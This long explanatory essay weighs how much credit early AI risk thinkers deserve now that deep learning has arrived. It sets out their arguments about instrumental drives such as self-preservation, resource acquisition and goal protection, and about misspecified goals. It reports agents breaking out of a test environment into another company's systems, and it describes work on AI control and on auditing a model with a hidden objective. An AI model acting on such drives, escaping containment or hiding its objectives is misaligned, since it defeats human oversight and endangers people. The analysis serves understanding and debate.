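# Crediting a correct risk priority reached through mistaken mechanisms: early AI risk thinkers and the deep-learning era

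## What the early AI risk thinkers predicted and how AI was built

The early AI risk thinkers were a small group of writers who argued, between about 2000 and 2014, that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day destroy humanity or deprive it of control over its future, and that the problem deserved serious work long before anyone could build such a machine. The two most prominent were Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, contributed one of the central arguments.

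The early AI risk thinkers concluded that AI belongs among the first concerns of anyone worried about humanity's future. They argued for this priority from a model of how people would build AI, how it would grow and how it would go wrong. Large neural networks, which companies train with vast amounts of data and computing power, have since made AI a central public concern. How much credit the early thinkers deserve depends on how the priority, the model and these systems relate to one another.

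### The early model

Put together from the main texts, the model is a chain of six steps:

1. A small team finds the missing insights into how intelligence works.
2. The team uses them to write a program that can rewrite its own code.
3. Each improvement makes the program better at finding the next one.
4. Within hours, days or weeks the program goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.
5. Its lead over everyone else becomes large enough for it to get its way across the world.
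6. It pursues a goal that its makers specified badly, and humanity does not survive the result, or no longer controls it.

Several authors supplied the steps, and they did not all hold them with the same confidence.

The oldest part of the prediction is the idea that machines could improve machines. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave the idea its standard form. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He also gave an economic reason to expect that progress would not stop for long at the human level.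 If engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, a machine at double the cost would probably be ultraintelligent.

Good was mostly hopeful. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and it only briefly mentions "the opposite possibility", that the human race becomes redundant. Darker predictions had already been made. In a timeline of the early literature in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage, and Good himself, who wrote in 1959 that the explosion might end in utopia or extermination, so the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". By 1970 Good had also explained that switching off the power might not work, because the machine could recommend who should be appointed to operate it.

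Writers after 2000 tried to turn this material into an argument. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field by Burden and colleagues (2023), describes a shift from speculation to reasoning with decision theory and probability, in line with mainstream AI research, which at the time modelled its systems as rational agents that maximize expected value. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and says that the Singularity Institute's purpose is to prevent such an explosion from causing a catastrophe.

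#### Insight, self-improvement and speed

The fullest early statement of the first five steps is a book chapter that Yudkowsky drafted in 2006, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". Yudkowsky (2006) doubted that a lack of large computers was holding AI back. He thought only missing knowledge separated the world from the dangerous regime, with no visible installation, such as an isotope centrifuge, to watch. He allowed that the more computing power people have, the less they need to understand. Natural selection is the limiting case, since it produced human intelligence by brute force with no understanding. But if knowledge is the main bottleneck, a small group with the right ideas could be the first to build such an AI.

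The next step is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves AI and the improved AI makes the next improvement. Yudkowsky had a strong form of this in mind, in which the program rewrites the code that does its thinking. Humans do nothing comparable, because although what they learn helps them learn more, their brains have changed little in ten thousand years.

To show why such a process might take off abruptly, he borrowed arithmetic from the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. If each self-improvement leads on average to *k* more, a single improvement produces 1 + *k* + *k*² + … in all. At *k* = 0.9994 the sum is 1/(1 − *k*), or about 1,667, and the process dies out, while at *k* = 1.0006 the sum has no limit. Fermi's team had added graphite and uranium steadily, layer by layer, yet the reaction became self-sustaining at one particular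 layer. Programmers making steady progress might likewise reach a point where self-improvement sustains itself.

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability within hours, days or weeks. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence more likely than not, though he refused to give narrow confidence intervals. Part of his case was that planning for a sudden jump is prudent, because such a plan should still leave people better off if AI grows slowly, while a plan that relies on slow growth fails catastrophically if the jump comes. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) describes a separate route to a fast takeoff, called computing overhang. If hardware keeps getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence remains out of reach, enormous amounts of cheap computing power will already be available to run that software when someone writes it.

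Thinking fast does not by itself give a program power over the physical world, so Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter describes how a program might gain that power. A very fast mind that has solved protein folding (how a protein's chemical sequence determines its shape) orders custom-made proteins by courier, uses them to build simple molecular machinery, and uses that to build better machinery, all in about a week. Yudkowsky presented this as only one path he could think of, and reasoned that a smarter mind would find a quicker one. He inferred what he called a first-mover effect, in which the outcome for everyone could depend on whichever mind crosses the threshold first. The economist Robin Hanson disputed this claim in a long debate with him.

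#### Goals

This would cause harm only if the program had a bad goal. Early AI risk thinkers argued separately that the goal would probably be bad and that almost any goal would lead to harm.

One concerns the difficulty of specifying a goal. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more powerful machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that a network trained on smiling faces might also respond to a tiny molecular picture of a smile. While the AI is weak, it can obtain smiles only by pleasing people, so the defect stays hidden. Once it can manufacture anything, the easiest way to satisfy the same criterion may be to fill the galaxy with miniature smiley faces, and by then the AI is too strong for its makers to correct.

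The other argument concerns how a capable agent pursues a goal, whatever the goal is. It relies on the idea of an expected-utility maximizer, an agent that values every outcome on one fixed scale of preferences. The agent always picks the action *a* with the largest sum of *P*(*o*|*a*) × *U*(*o*) over all outcomes, where *U*(*o*) is the value of outcome *o* and *P*(*o*|*a*) is its probability given *a*.

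An example from Bostrom, retold by Burden and colleagues, shows how literal such an agent is. Its task is to make one million paperclips and then shut down safely, and it values success at 1 and failure at 0. After making and counting the paperclips, the agent is almost certain that it has succeeded, but it may have miscounted, or a stray gamma ray may have disrupted its hardware. Another count would slightly raise the probability of success, and the agent's values give it no reason not to do one. So it counts again, and it has a reason to turn the planet into counting equipment.

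In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007; published in conference proceedings in February 2008) argued that self-improvement pushes AI systems toward becoming agents of this sort. A goal-seeking system will tend to model and improve its own workings, and in doing so it will tend to clarify its goals and express them as a utility function. Later writers defended the step to a utility function with coherence arguments. The system then has reason to protect that function from changes, to protect itself, and to acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design, including neural networks, would have them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot. More computing power would improve its play, as would money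 for chess books and tutors, so the harmless goal of winning at chess gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) put the point in more careful philosophical terms and named it instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The orthogonality thesis implies that a very intelligent machine would not automatically become wise or kind. Even if its goal were pointless, it would still have use for the things people need, according to the convergence thesis.

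Both theses are weaker than their popular versions. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible, not which ones engineers will produce. The convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, and Bostrom listed exceptions even to the rule that an agent will guard its final goals. For instance, an agent might openly adopt keeping promises as a final goal so that others can trust it in a deal. Bostrom also disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

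#### Bostrom's synthesis and its hedges

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas together and introduced them to a wide public. Bostrom calls the first program in the chain, which is meant to grow by improving itself, a "seed AI". According to *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a review by Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, Bostrom treats the growth of intelligence as optimization power divided by recalcitrance, or the effort going into improving the system divided by the difficulty of improving it.

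While human developers do the work, the effort grows only as fast as their team and its tools. Past a "crossover point", the system does most of the work on itself, and the effort grows with the system's own ability, *I*. If recalcitrance stays at a constant *R*, the formula gives d*I*/d*t* = *cI*/*R* for some constant *c*, and ability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, the two cancel and growth is only linear. So even with this feedback, a fast takeoff requires recalcitrance to be low and stay low.

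Bostrom also says in the book that a single project might get far enough ahead of the others to achieve its goals worldwide, whatever those goals are. He calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

Bostrom also considered other scenarios. Brundage notes that the book describes several routes to superintelligence besides AI, including fast-running emulations of human brains, genetic enhancement, brain-machine interfaces and large networks of people and machines. Bostrom thought AI was the most plausible route. He wrote that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded", and the outcomes he considered ranged from extremely good to human extinction. He said in the preface that he expected to have made many mistakes.

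In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) made only a loose prediction about when human-level machines would arrive. He observed that forecasters had been placing them about twenty years away ever since the 1940s, and said there was a fairly sizeable chance of them by the middle of this century, with some chance of their arriving much sooner or much later. He was firmer about what would come next, saying that progress might not even slow down at human level. He held that an intelligence explosion would deserve the utmost seriousness even if its probability were known to be only moderately small.

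### How engineers built AI from 2012 to 2026

Deep learning means building AI by training many-layered neural networks on data instead of writing out the rules by hand. A neural network is a long calculation carried out by layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes a number on to the next layer. The weights start as random numbers. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the output is, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers choose the shape of the network, the data and the measure of error, but the training process sets the individual weights, and in a large network engineers mostly cannot say what a given weight is for.

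Researchers had invented such networks decades earlier, but according to Burden and colleagues, hardware only became powerful enough to run versions with many layers around 2012. Over the following years, neural networks became the dominant method for image recognition, reached human-level play in most Atari video games, beat a world champion at Go and the world champion team at the computer game Dota 2, and made a promising breakthrough on protein folding. Nearly all of these were separate systems, each built for one task.

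The computing power used to train the leading systems grew along with their results. From 1960 to about 2012 it doubled roughly every two years, or grew by about 40 percent a year. Burden and colleagues give two conflicting estimates for the period since. One is a doubling every 3.4 months, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. The other is a doubling every 5.7 months until about 2015 and every 9.9 months after that. Even doubling every 9.9 months means more than twofold growth a year.

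General-purpose systems came from language models, which learn to predict the next word in a text. The transformer, a network design from 2017, let developers train much larger models on much more text, in a stage known as pretraining. To predict many kinds of writing well, a model has to learn grammar, facts, styles and some patterns of reasoning, and developers found that one pretrained model could do many jobs. Users of GPT-3, which the company OpenAI released in 2020, could describe a task in ordinary words, perhaps with a few examples, and the same model would do sums, summarize, answer questions or write essays, though nobody had built it specifically for any of these tasks.

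A freshly pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, which makes it an unreliable assistant. Developers therefore train it further, much of the time with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In one version, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the model to produce answers that the second network rates highly. From 2024 on, developers also applied reinforcement learning on a large scale to problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. Models trained this way write out long stretches of working before they answer.

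Most recently, developers have turned models into agents by connecting them to tools such as a web browser, a command line or other software. The model outputs an action, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result as new input, repeating this in a loop. A system whose training began with predicting words can therefore work on a task for hours, and developers can run many copies at once.

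Such a system has no written utility function. Its general tendencies are in its weights, and it receives each task as text. Training does optimize something, though. Burden and colleagues point out that reinforcement learners typically learn to maximize expected reward, and that most other learning systems learn to minimize some measure of error. This doesn't settle whether the finished network pursues any single goal of its own.

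The early writers considered neural networks. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, work massively in parallel, handle ordinary language with ease, and learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. Bostrom described neural networks as one of the techniques that had revived AI in the 1990s, and credited them with finding hidden patterns in data that nobody had first worked out by hand. Yudkowsky scornfully compared the early belief that a layered network would turn out intelligent to alchemy. But in the same chapter, he warned that catastrophe could come from an AI built through an "accretion of working algorithms" by makers who had no deep understanding of how the whole system worked but trusted that it would be friendly.

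### Four meanings of "they were right"

People who say that the early thinkers were right can mean quite different things:

- AI would matter greatly, on the scale of the largest changes in human history.
- AI would be dangerous, so that serious harm, up to the loss of human control, was a real possibility.
- Catastrophe is likely unless people do something difficult to prevent it.
- It would happen by this mechanism, the six-step chain from insight to takeoff to a badly specified goal.

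Someone can believe that AI is important, that it is dangerous, or that it is likely to cause catastrophe. The last and strongest belief implies the other two, but someone can hold either of those without thinking catastrophe likely. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected machines to transform the world by 2045, but Burden and colleagues describe him as much more optimistic about human control over them than the writer Vernor Vinge, who had raised the possibility of human extinction in a 1993 essay. Treating AI risk as a priority doesn't require believing that catastrophe is likely. On Bostrom's reasoning, a moderately small probability of extinction is enough to put AI among humanity's first concerns. Brundage reads Bostrom's book as also claiming that the default outcome of building superintelligence is likely to be catastrophic.

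The mechanism is a different kind of claim, because it is the model itself. Someone can reject it and still think catastrophe likely, since an AI might do great harm after a slow rise, with several rivals of equal strength, or with goals that no one wrote down. The chain of events leading to catastrophe also can't be more probable than the catastrophe itself, and each added step can only lower the chain's probability. Yudkowsky warned readers before laying out his own scenarios that added detail makes a story less probable, though people tend to find the detailed story more convincing.

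## The case for substantial credit

The favourable view has two versions. One credits the early AI risk thinkers with good judgement for taking the risk seriously when most informed people did not, whatever they got wrong about how engineers would build AI. The other also credits the core of their model, on the ground that a very capable machine with the wrong goals is dangerous however it is built.

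### Credit for judgement

In 2026 the journalist Dylan Matthews argued for crediting the judgement of early AI risk thinkers, which he had criticised eleven years earlier. In the summer of 2015 he went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to work out from evidence how to do the most good. He knew them mainly as people who gave money to global health charities and campaigned for farm animals, but most of his conversations at the conference were about AI risk. He complained in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) that people with computer science degrees had persuaded each other that the way to save the world was to do computer science. Several attendees told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" compared with AI risk.

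Matthews objected in particular to an argument from very large numbers. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes the estimate behind it in his reply, *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). Bostrom thought 10⁵² people, each living a hundred years, could exist in future if humanity learns to travel between solar systems and emulate brains on computers. If the estimate has a 1 percent chance of being correct, then lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percent is worth 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰, or 10³⁰ lives. In a passage that Ball (2021) reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*, Matthews answered that this logic could defend "just about anything".

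The argument from large numbers would have recommended the same research even if neural networks had stopped improving in 2016, so their success does not confirm it. Credit for judgement has to rest on the more ordinary belief that powerful AI was likely enough, and might come soon enough, to be worth preparing for.

Matthews has completely changed his mind about that belief. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong in 2015. The people he met then were all open to the idea that AI could be hugely important, would probably improve quickly, and had a significant chance of changing politics, the economy and people's lives. They also thought that helping society adapt was among the most important things anyone could do with a career. Matthews doesn't think he should have adopted their exact views on how dangerous AI was,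 since they disagreed with each other then and still do. His claim that they were right is therefore close to the mildest version, that AI would matter greatly.

Matthews blames two rules of thumb. He had assumed that if the problem were real, computer scientists would already be issuing joint statements, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. Neither was happening, and he took that as evidence against the worry. He now thinks mainstream institutions are worse at predicting than he had supposed, or have less reason to try. He points out that most computer scientists did not expect deep learning to scale as far as it has.

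Matthews's other rule was to distrust anything that sounded like futurism. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but he thought a machine that could outsmart a person required too many leaps of imagination. In 2015 the transformer did not exist, and the case for worrying about such a machine depended heavily on abstract reasoning and extrapolation. Matthews still considers this a risky way to predict the future, though he says it worked "shockingly well in this case". As an example of its failure, he cites the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists with a poor forecasting record. That example is awkward for his argument because the failures and the success came partly from the same circle. The main founder of the Singularity Institute had belonged to the Extropian discussion group, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of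 Doomsday* (2015).

Matthews's lesson is to trust this community "much, much more", which he calls a blunt heuristic. He supports it with more recent forecasts. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two forecasters from the same community, made predictions about AI in 2025. He describes their predictions as very accurate, except that they mostly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. By the time Matthews wrote, it was heading for $650 to $700 billion.

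These are good forecasts, but they are weak evidence about the reasoning in Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's work, because they came a decade after the early texts, from people who could extrapolate from years of deep-learning results. Matthews also now works for the foundation formerly known as Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, so he isn't a neutral convert. In practice he asks for fairly little. His default response to a prediction that the economy will grow by 30 percent a year is still extreme scepticism, though in 2015 he would have dismissed it outright.

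### What contemporaries believed

How impressive the early thinkers' judgement was depends on what other well-informed people believed at the time, since nobody earns much credit for a prediction that everyone was making.

In 2009 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist and then president of the main professional association for AI researchers, gathered a group of researchers at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term consequences of their work. The New Yorker reports that most were sceptical of an intelligence explosion and thought near-term problems deserved the attention. Bart Selman of Cornell, who helped to organize the meeting, described the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen." David McAllester, who led the discussion of long-term control, was less comfortable, because it felt like hubris to him for the group to declare itself 99 percent certain of being safe for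 fifty years.

By 2015 deep learning was breaking records in vision and speech, but many experts still dismissed worries about AI risk. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told The New Yorker that AI was "eons away". Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, called the idea of superintelligent machines enslaving or destroying people "purely science fiction" (Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*). Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and was then chief scientist at Baidu, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. He said in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* that an AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that this was too far off for him to work on productively. One contributor to Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) called the preoccupation "the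 smart person's Kool Aid".

Some of these experts misjudged their own field over much shorter periods. In October 2014, Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that at least twenty years of basic research would be needed before a machine could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a network that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio replied that the network was only associating objects with words and did not understand what it saw.

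Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for deep learning with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, gives the most useful testimony. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalled in 2023 that he had thought human-level AI plausible but "decades to centuries away", and that the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. When ChatGPT appeared, he looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was impressed. Its command of language was "completely unexpected, for me and many others". His estimate for human-level AI fell to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, tells a similar story in *On being wrong about AI*. He changed his mind during the pandemic and took a post at OpenAI to work on safety. LeCun was still calling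 existential fears about AI "preposterous" after Bengio and Hinton had changed their minds, according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*.

The early thinkers did better than some of the people who knew most about neural networks, but the contrast is less sharp than these quotations suggest. In January 2015 a meeting in Puerto Rico led to an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", which LeCun, Hinton and Bengio all signed (Korbonits 2015, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*). Alexander complained that journalists kept quoting the same few sceptics, and in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* he listed respected researchers who took superintelligence or its risks seriously. They included McAllester; Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

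Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made the best forecast on Alexander's list. He expected an AI boom around 2020, followed by a decade of rapid progress. He thought AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, though many people would not accept this. He expected the risks to start to matter in practice after that.

The early thinkers were also not unusual in how soon they expected human-level AI. In a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, AI researchers' median estimates were a 50 percent chance by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. People who already took the idea seriously may have been more likely to respond. Bostrom himself thought these estimates gave too little weight to later dates.

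The real disagreement was about what to do if the problem was decades away. In March 2016, Ng told an audience that he did not object to committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it" (Fortune, 2016). Bengio was glad that some people studied AI safety and carried on with his own research. In a survey published in 2016 by Oren Etzioni, another well-known AI researcher, 67.5 percent of respondents expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years. Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

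Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that by the same logic people should ignore climate change. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" to Etzioni's survey and was worried anyway. Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about danger, whereas Bostrom had in his survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who responded to Bostrom saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity.

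The early thinkers look best for having made the problem a priority. Many other researchers agreed that it was possible and perhaps serious, but few thought it was a reason to change their work. When language models improved much faster than most people expected, those who had waited for clearer signs had less time than they had counted on.

### Credit for the core of the model

In *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (2015), Luke Muehlhauser, who had led Yudkowsky's institute until earlier that year, listed answers to critics of AI risk and labeled each exchange with the mistake he thought the critic had made. In six of the nine replies he wrote himself, the label includes timelines, meaning how soon advanced AI would come. In three, including those to Ng and LeCun, it includes "malevolence confusion", the assumption that an AI would have to turn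 evil to be dangerous.

Those who credit the core of the model think this second mistake hid the actual argument. Dafoe and Russell say the risk comes from deploying "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives", with results that are hard to predict and perhaps impossible to reverse. The risk need not involve malice or consciousness, they say. They trace the problem to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who stated it in 1960, and add that Bostrom did not base his case on superhuman AI being imminent.

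The early writers argued that a machine's objective will probably differ from what people want, and that a capable machine will pursue that objective in ways its makers never thought of. If the machine is capable enough, its makers may be unable to stop it or undo what it has done. In a passage Alexander quotes, Russell credits Omohundro and Bostrom with explaining how misaligned values and growing capability combine, "perhaps even" to the point of human extinction.

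Neither point depends on who wrote the code, or on whether anyone wrote it, so the argument's defenders think it carries over to deep learning. Omohundro had said from the start that his "drives" would appear in neural networks as well, and Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces was about such a network. On this view, the self-rewriting program was one guess about how a machine might become very capable, and the danger comes from the capability, however the machine acquires it. It is harder to say whether the early case for the priority could have done without the parts of the model that failed.

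Bengio's change of mind gives this view some support. By 2023 he was worried about losing control of superhuman AI, and his reasons came from neural networks and did not depend on a program that rewrites its own code. He cites Hinton's argument that computers running on the same principles as human intelligence would automatically surpass it, because digital machines can copy what they learn to one another far faster than people can through speech, which carries about 39 bits a second. He also saw that developers could easily turn a chatbot into an agent that pursues goals on the internet, and he concluded that nobody yet knew how to control such an agent.

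Muehlhauser returned to the subject in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. He wanted to know how prescient the early writers had been, so he had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read four documents from before 2015 and assess each in the light of what people knew by that summer. His prompt was roughly "How accurate or prescient does the document seem?", and he also asked which claims were most clearly false or overconfident. He then told Claude to check its findings and correct any problems, but did not otherwise steer it. He summarized the results in a line each:

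| Document | Muehlhauser's summary of Claude's assessment |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and global risk (drafted 2006) | "shape of the problem mostly right", technology mostly wrong |
| Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) | Some of the drives have now appeared, in AIs unlike the ones Omohundro expected |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (drafted 2013) | The same verdict as for Yudkowsky's chapter |
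| A 2013 conversation between Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei | Yudkowsky was both "the most wrong and the most prescient person in the room" |

The verdict on Omohundro matters most here. If some of the drives he described have appeared in systems built very differently from the ones he had in mind, anyone who thinks the core of the argument is independent of architecture would have predicted it.

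The exercise is weak evidence, though. Muehlhauser had not vetted the assessments, which Claude had both written and checked. Muehlhauser chose the documents and had taken part in the 2013 conversation, as had Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. "The shape of the problem" is also vague enough to fit many outcomes. There was no comparison group. Applying the same prompt to the Asilomar panel's conclusions or to Etzioni's articles would have given some idea of how much better the early thinkers did than their critics.

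### Whether being right made a difference

A commenter on Matthews's post raised a different objection, that the people who worried about AI may have changed very little. The commenter argued that *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had made dangerous machines familiar long before, and that companies would have studied the inner workings of their models anyway, because customers don't want a black box. Yudkowsky's institute had existed for 25 years and Redwood Research, another safety organization, for five, and the commenter could not name a breakthrough by either. Perhaps effective altruists would have done more good by sticking to malaria nets and getting hens out of cages.

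Someone answered that malaria nets look much worse if AI kills everyone within a few years. That reply works only for people who already think such a catastrophe is likely. Another commenter gave the better answer that being right about where AI was heading deserved credit even if it had changed nothing. This commenter had expected AI to come to nothing and found a forecast of artificial general intelligence by 2047 ludicrously optimistic.

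Others did claim practical results, listing government AI safety institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, training programmes for safety researchers, and policy work, much of it by people who accepted lower pay or less glamorous jobs. One of them conceded that some of this would have happened anyway, but probably later. The same person singled out Redwood's work on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers.

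The commenters also argued over an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. Two of the successful teams used an interpretability tool, which picks out patterns inside the network, so the sceptic was wrong to suspect that all three had simply searched the training data. The third team, which was not allowed to use the tool, did search the data. The experiment shows that auditors with enough access can find a hidden objective, but it is weaker evidence that they needed the tool, since one team succeeded without it.

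Another commenter pointed out that institutes and training programmes are steps towards safety, but that nobody had shown they made anyone safer. The person who had listed them largely agreed. AI had not yet caused a disaster, so nobody could claim to have prevented one. The warnings may also have done harm, as henryaj argues in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, because some of the people who took them most seriously went on to help build the technology.

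Bengio's account illustrates the effect of the early arguments more concretely. Reading a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* made him more aware that humanity might lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but went on with his research much as before, because the danger still seemed far off. ChatGPT made the danger seem closer, and in 2023 he signed a letter calling for more caution with systems more powerful than GPT-4.

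## The case for little credit

Critics of the early AI risk thinkers point to their other predictions. The best-known list of failures, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022), concerns Yudkowsky. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, published it after Yudkowsky had written that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone and that people could only hope to "die with dignity". Garfinkel worried that many readers, especially newcomers, were deferring to Yudkowsky by moving their beliefs towards his because of who he is, independently of his arguments.

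Garfinkel concludes that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. But he recommends reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and he thinks AI may deserve more attention than any other existential risk. So he accepts something close to the priority on AI risk, and disputes only whether Yudkowsky, its most prominent advocate, has earned special trust.

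### The failed predictions

In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it and that it could destroy the planet. Garfinkel reads this as a prediction of human extinction by default.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) called nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and proposed building a self-improving AI powerful enough to prevent catastrophe before nanotechnology arrived. By the Singularity he meant the creation of an intelligence smarter than any human. He wanted this AI by 2010 and preferably by 2005. In case nanotechnology came first, he suggested designing survival stations in space, because he thought preserving the species had to take precedence over saving the six billion people then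 alive.

He did hedge the dates in the plan. He described 2010 as a probable deadline rather than the most likely date, and said that both technologies might develop more slowly. Still, 2010 passed without the machines he feared. The plan also weakens the case for crediting Yudkowsky with seeing the danger of AI from the start. His institute began as an attempt to build superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and he came to see AI as the main threat only later, after he had been wrong about another technology.

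The second failure concerns Yudkowsky's own project. In 2001 the Singularity Institute's best guess was that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. A defender of Yudkowsky pointed out that the institute, in the same passage, called this "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. Yudkowsky's messages to a mailing list at the time were more confident.

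In January 2001 a correspondent remarked that Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, replied that he used to imagine the whole human race linking up its computers to build the AI, but had since worked out how to build it himself on a cluster of ordinary machines. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, reasoning that the brain needs so many neurons working at once mainly because each one is slow. He wrote that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far" beyond the expected date.

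That October, Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Posthuman Politics*, gave a probability curve for the date of the Singularity that peaked in 2008–2010 and fell below 5 percent at 2005 and at 2020. If he meant that there was less than a 5 percent chance of it coming before 2005 and less than a 5 percent chance of it coming after 2020, he was at least 90 percent sure that it would come between those years. His forecast assumed that world events went on more or less as usual and that the Singularity Institute existed, and both conditions held. Three months later, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: When Singularity?*, kept the 2005–2020 range and thought 2008–2015 was the more likely part of it.

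The "only a guess" defence mostly fails. By 2020 the institute had built no such AI, and GPT-3, the most impressive language model, came from another organization and worked on different principles. Shane Legg's forecast of human-level AI in the mid-2020s has held up much better, and Yudkowsky had called a date in that range ridiculous.

The third failure is Flare, a programming language that the institute planned as a first step towards its AI. According to its 2001 documentation, programmers would use Flare to solve problems they "cannot realistically" solve in any other language. Little came of it, and a commenter who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003 recalled that hardly anyone put effort into the language. Flare was therefore a small failure as a project, but it is a good example of announcing the value of work before doing it.

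Garfinkel suspects the same of Yudkowsky's theories of intelligence. As late as 2005, Yudkowsky seems to have thought his latest theory might let a very small team of brilliant programmers build a general AI. Garfinkel admits he had not properly read the papers on these theories, and judges them by the lack of promising later work that builds on them. That is a fair test of whether the theories were a short route to AI, though we can learn little from it about their other merits.

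He does not cite what is perhaps the most direct miss, Yudkowsky's denial in his plan that creating a mind was "a matter of a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". Yudkowsky thought it would take an enormous amount of brilliant, original programming. Deep learning is much closer to the approach he rejected. Yet in the same document he called source code the natural domain of AI, and expected AI's first commercial use to be as a tool that helps programmers find bugs and lowers the cost of writing software. Programmers now use AI models in much this way. Someone looking only for Yudkowsky's failures, or only for his successes, would miss one of these two passages.

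### Cherry-picking, youth and disavowal

Garfinkel calls his own examples cherry-picked and says a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He thinks a selective list is fair in this case because Yudkowsky is already highly respected and often draws attention to his own successful predictions.

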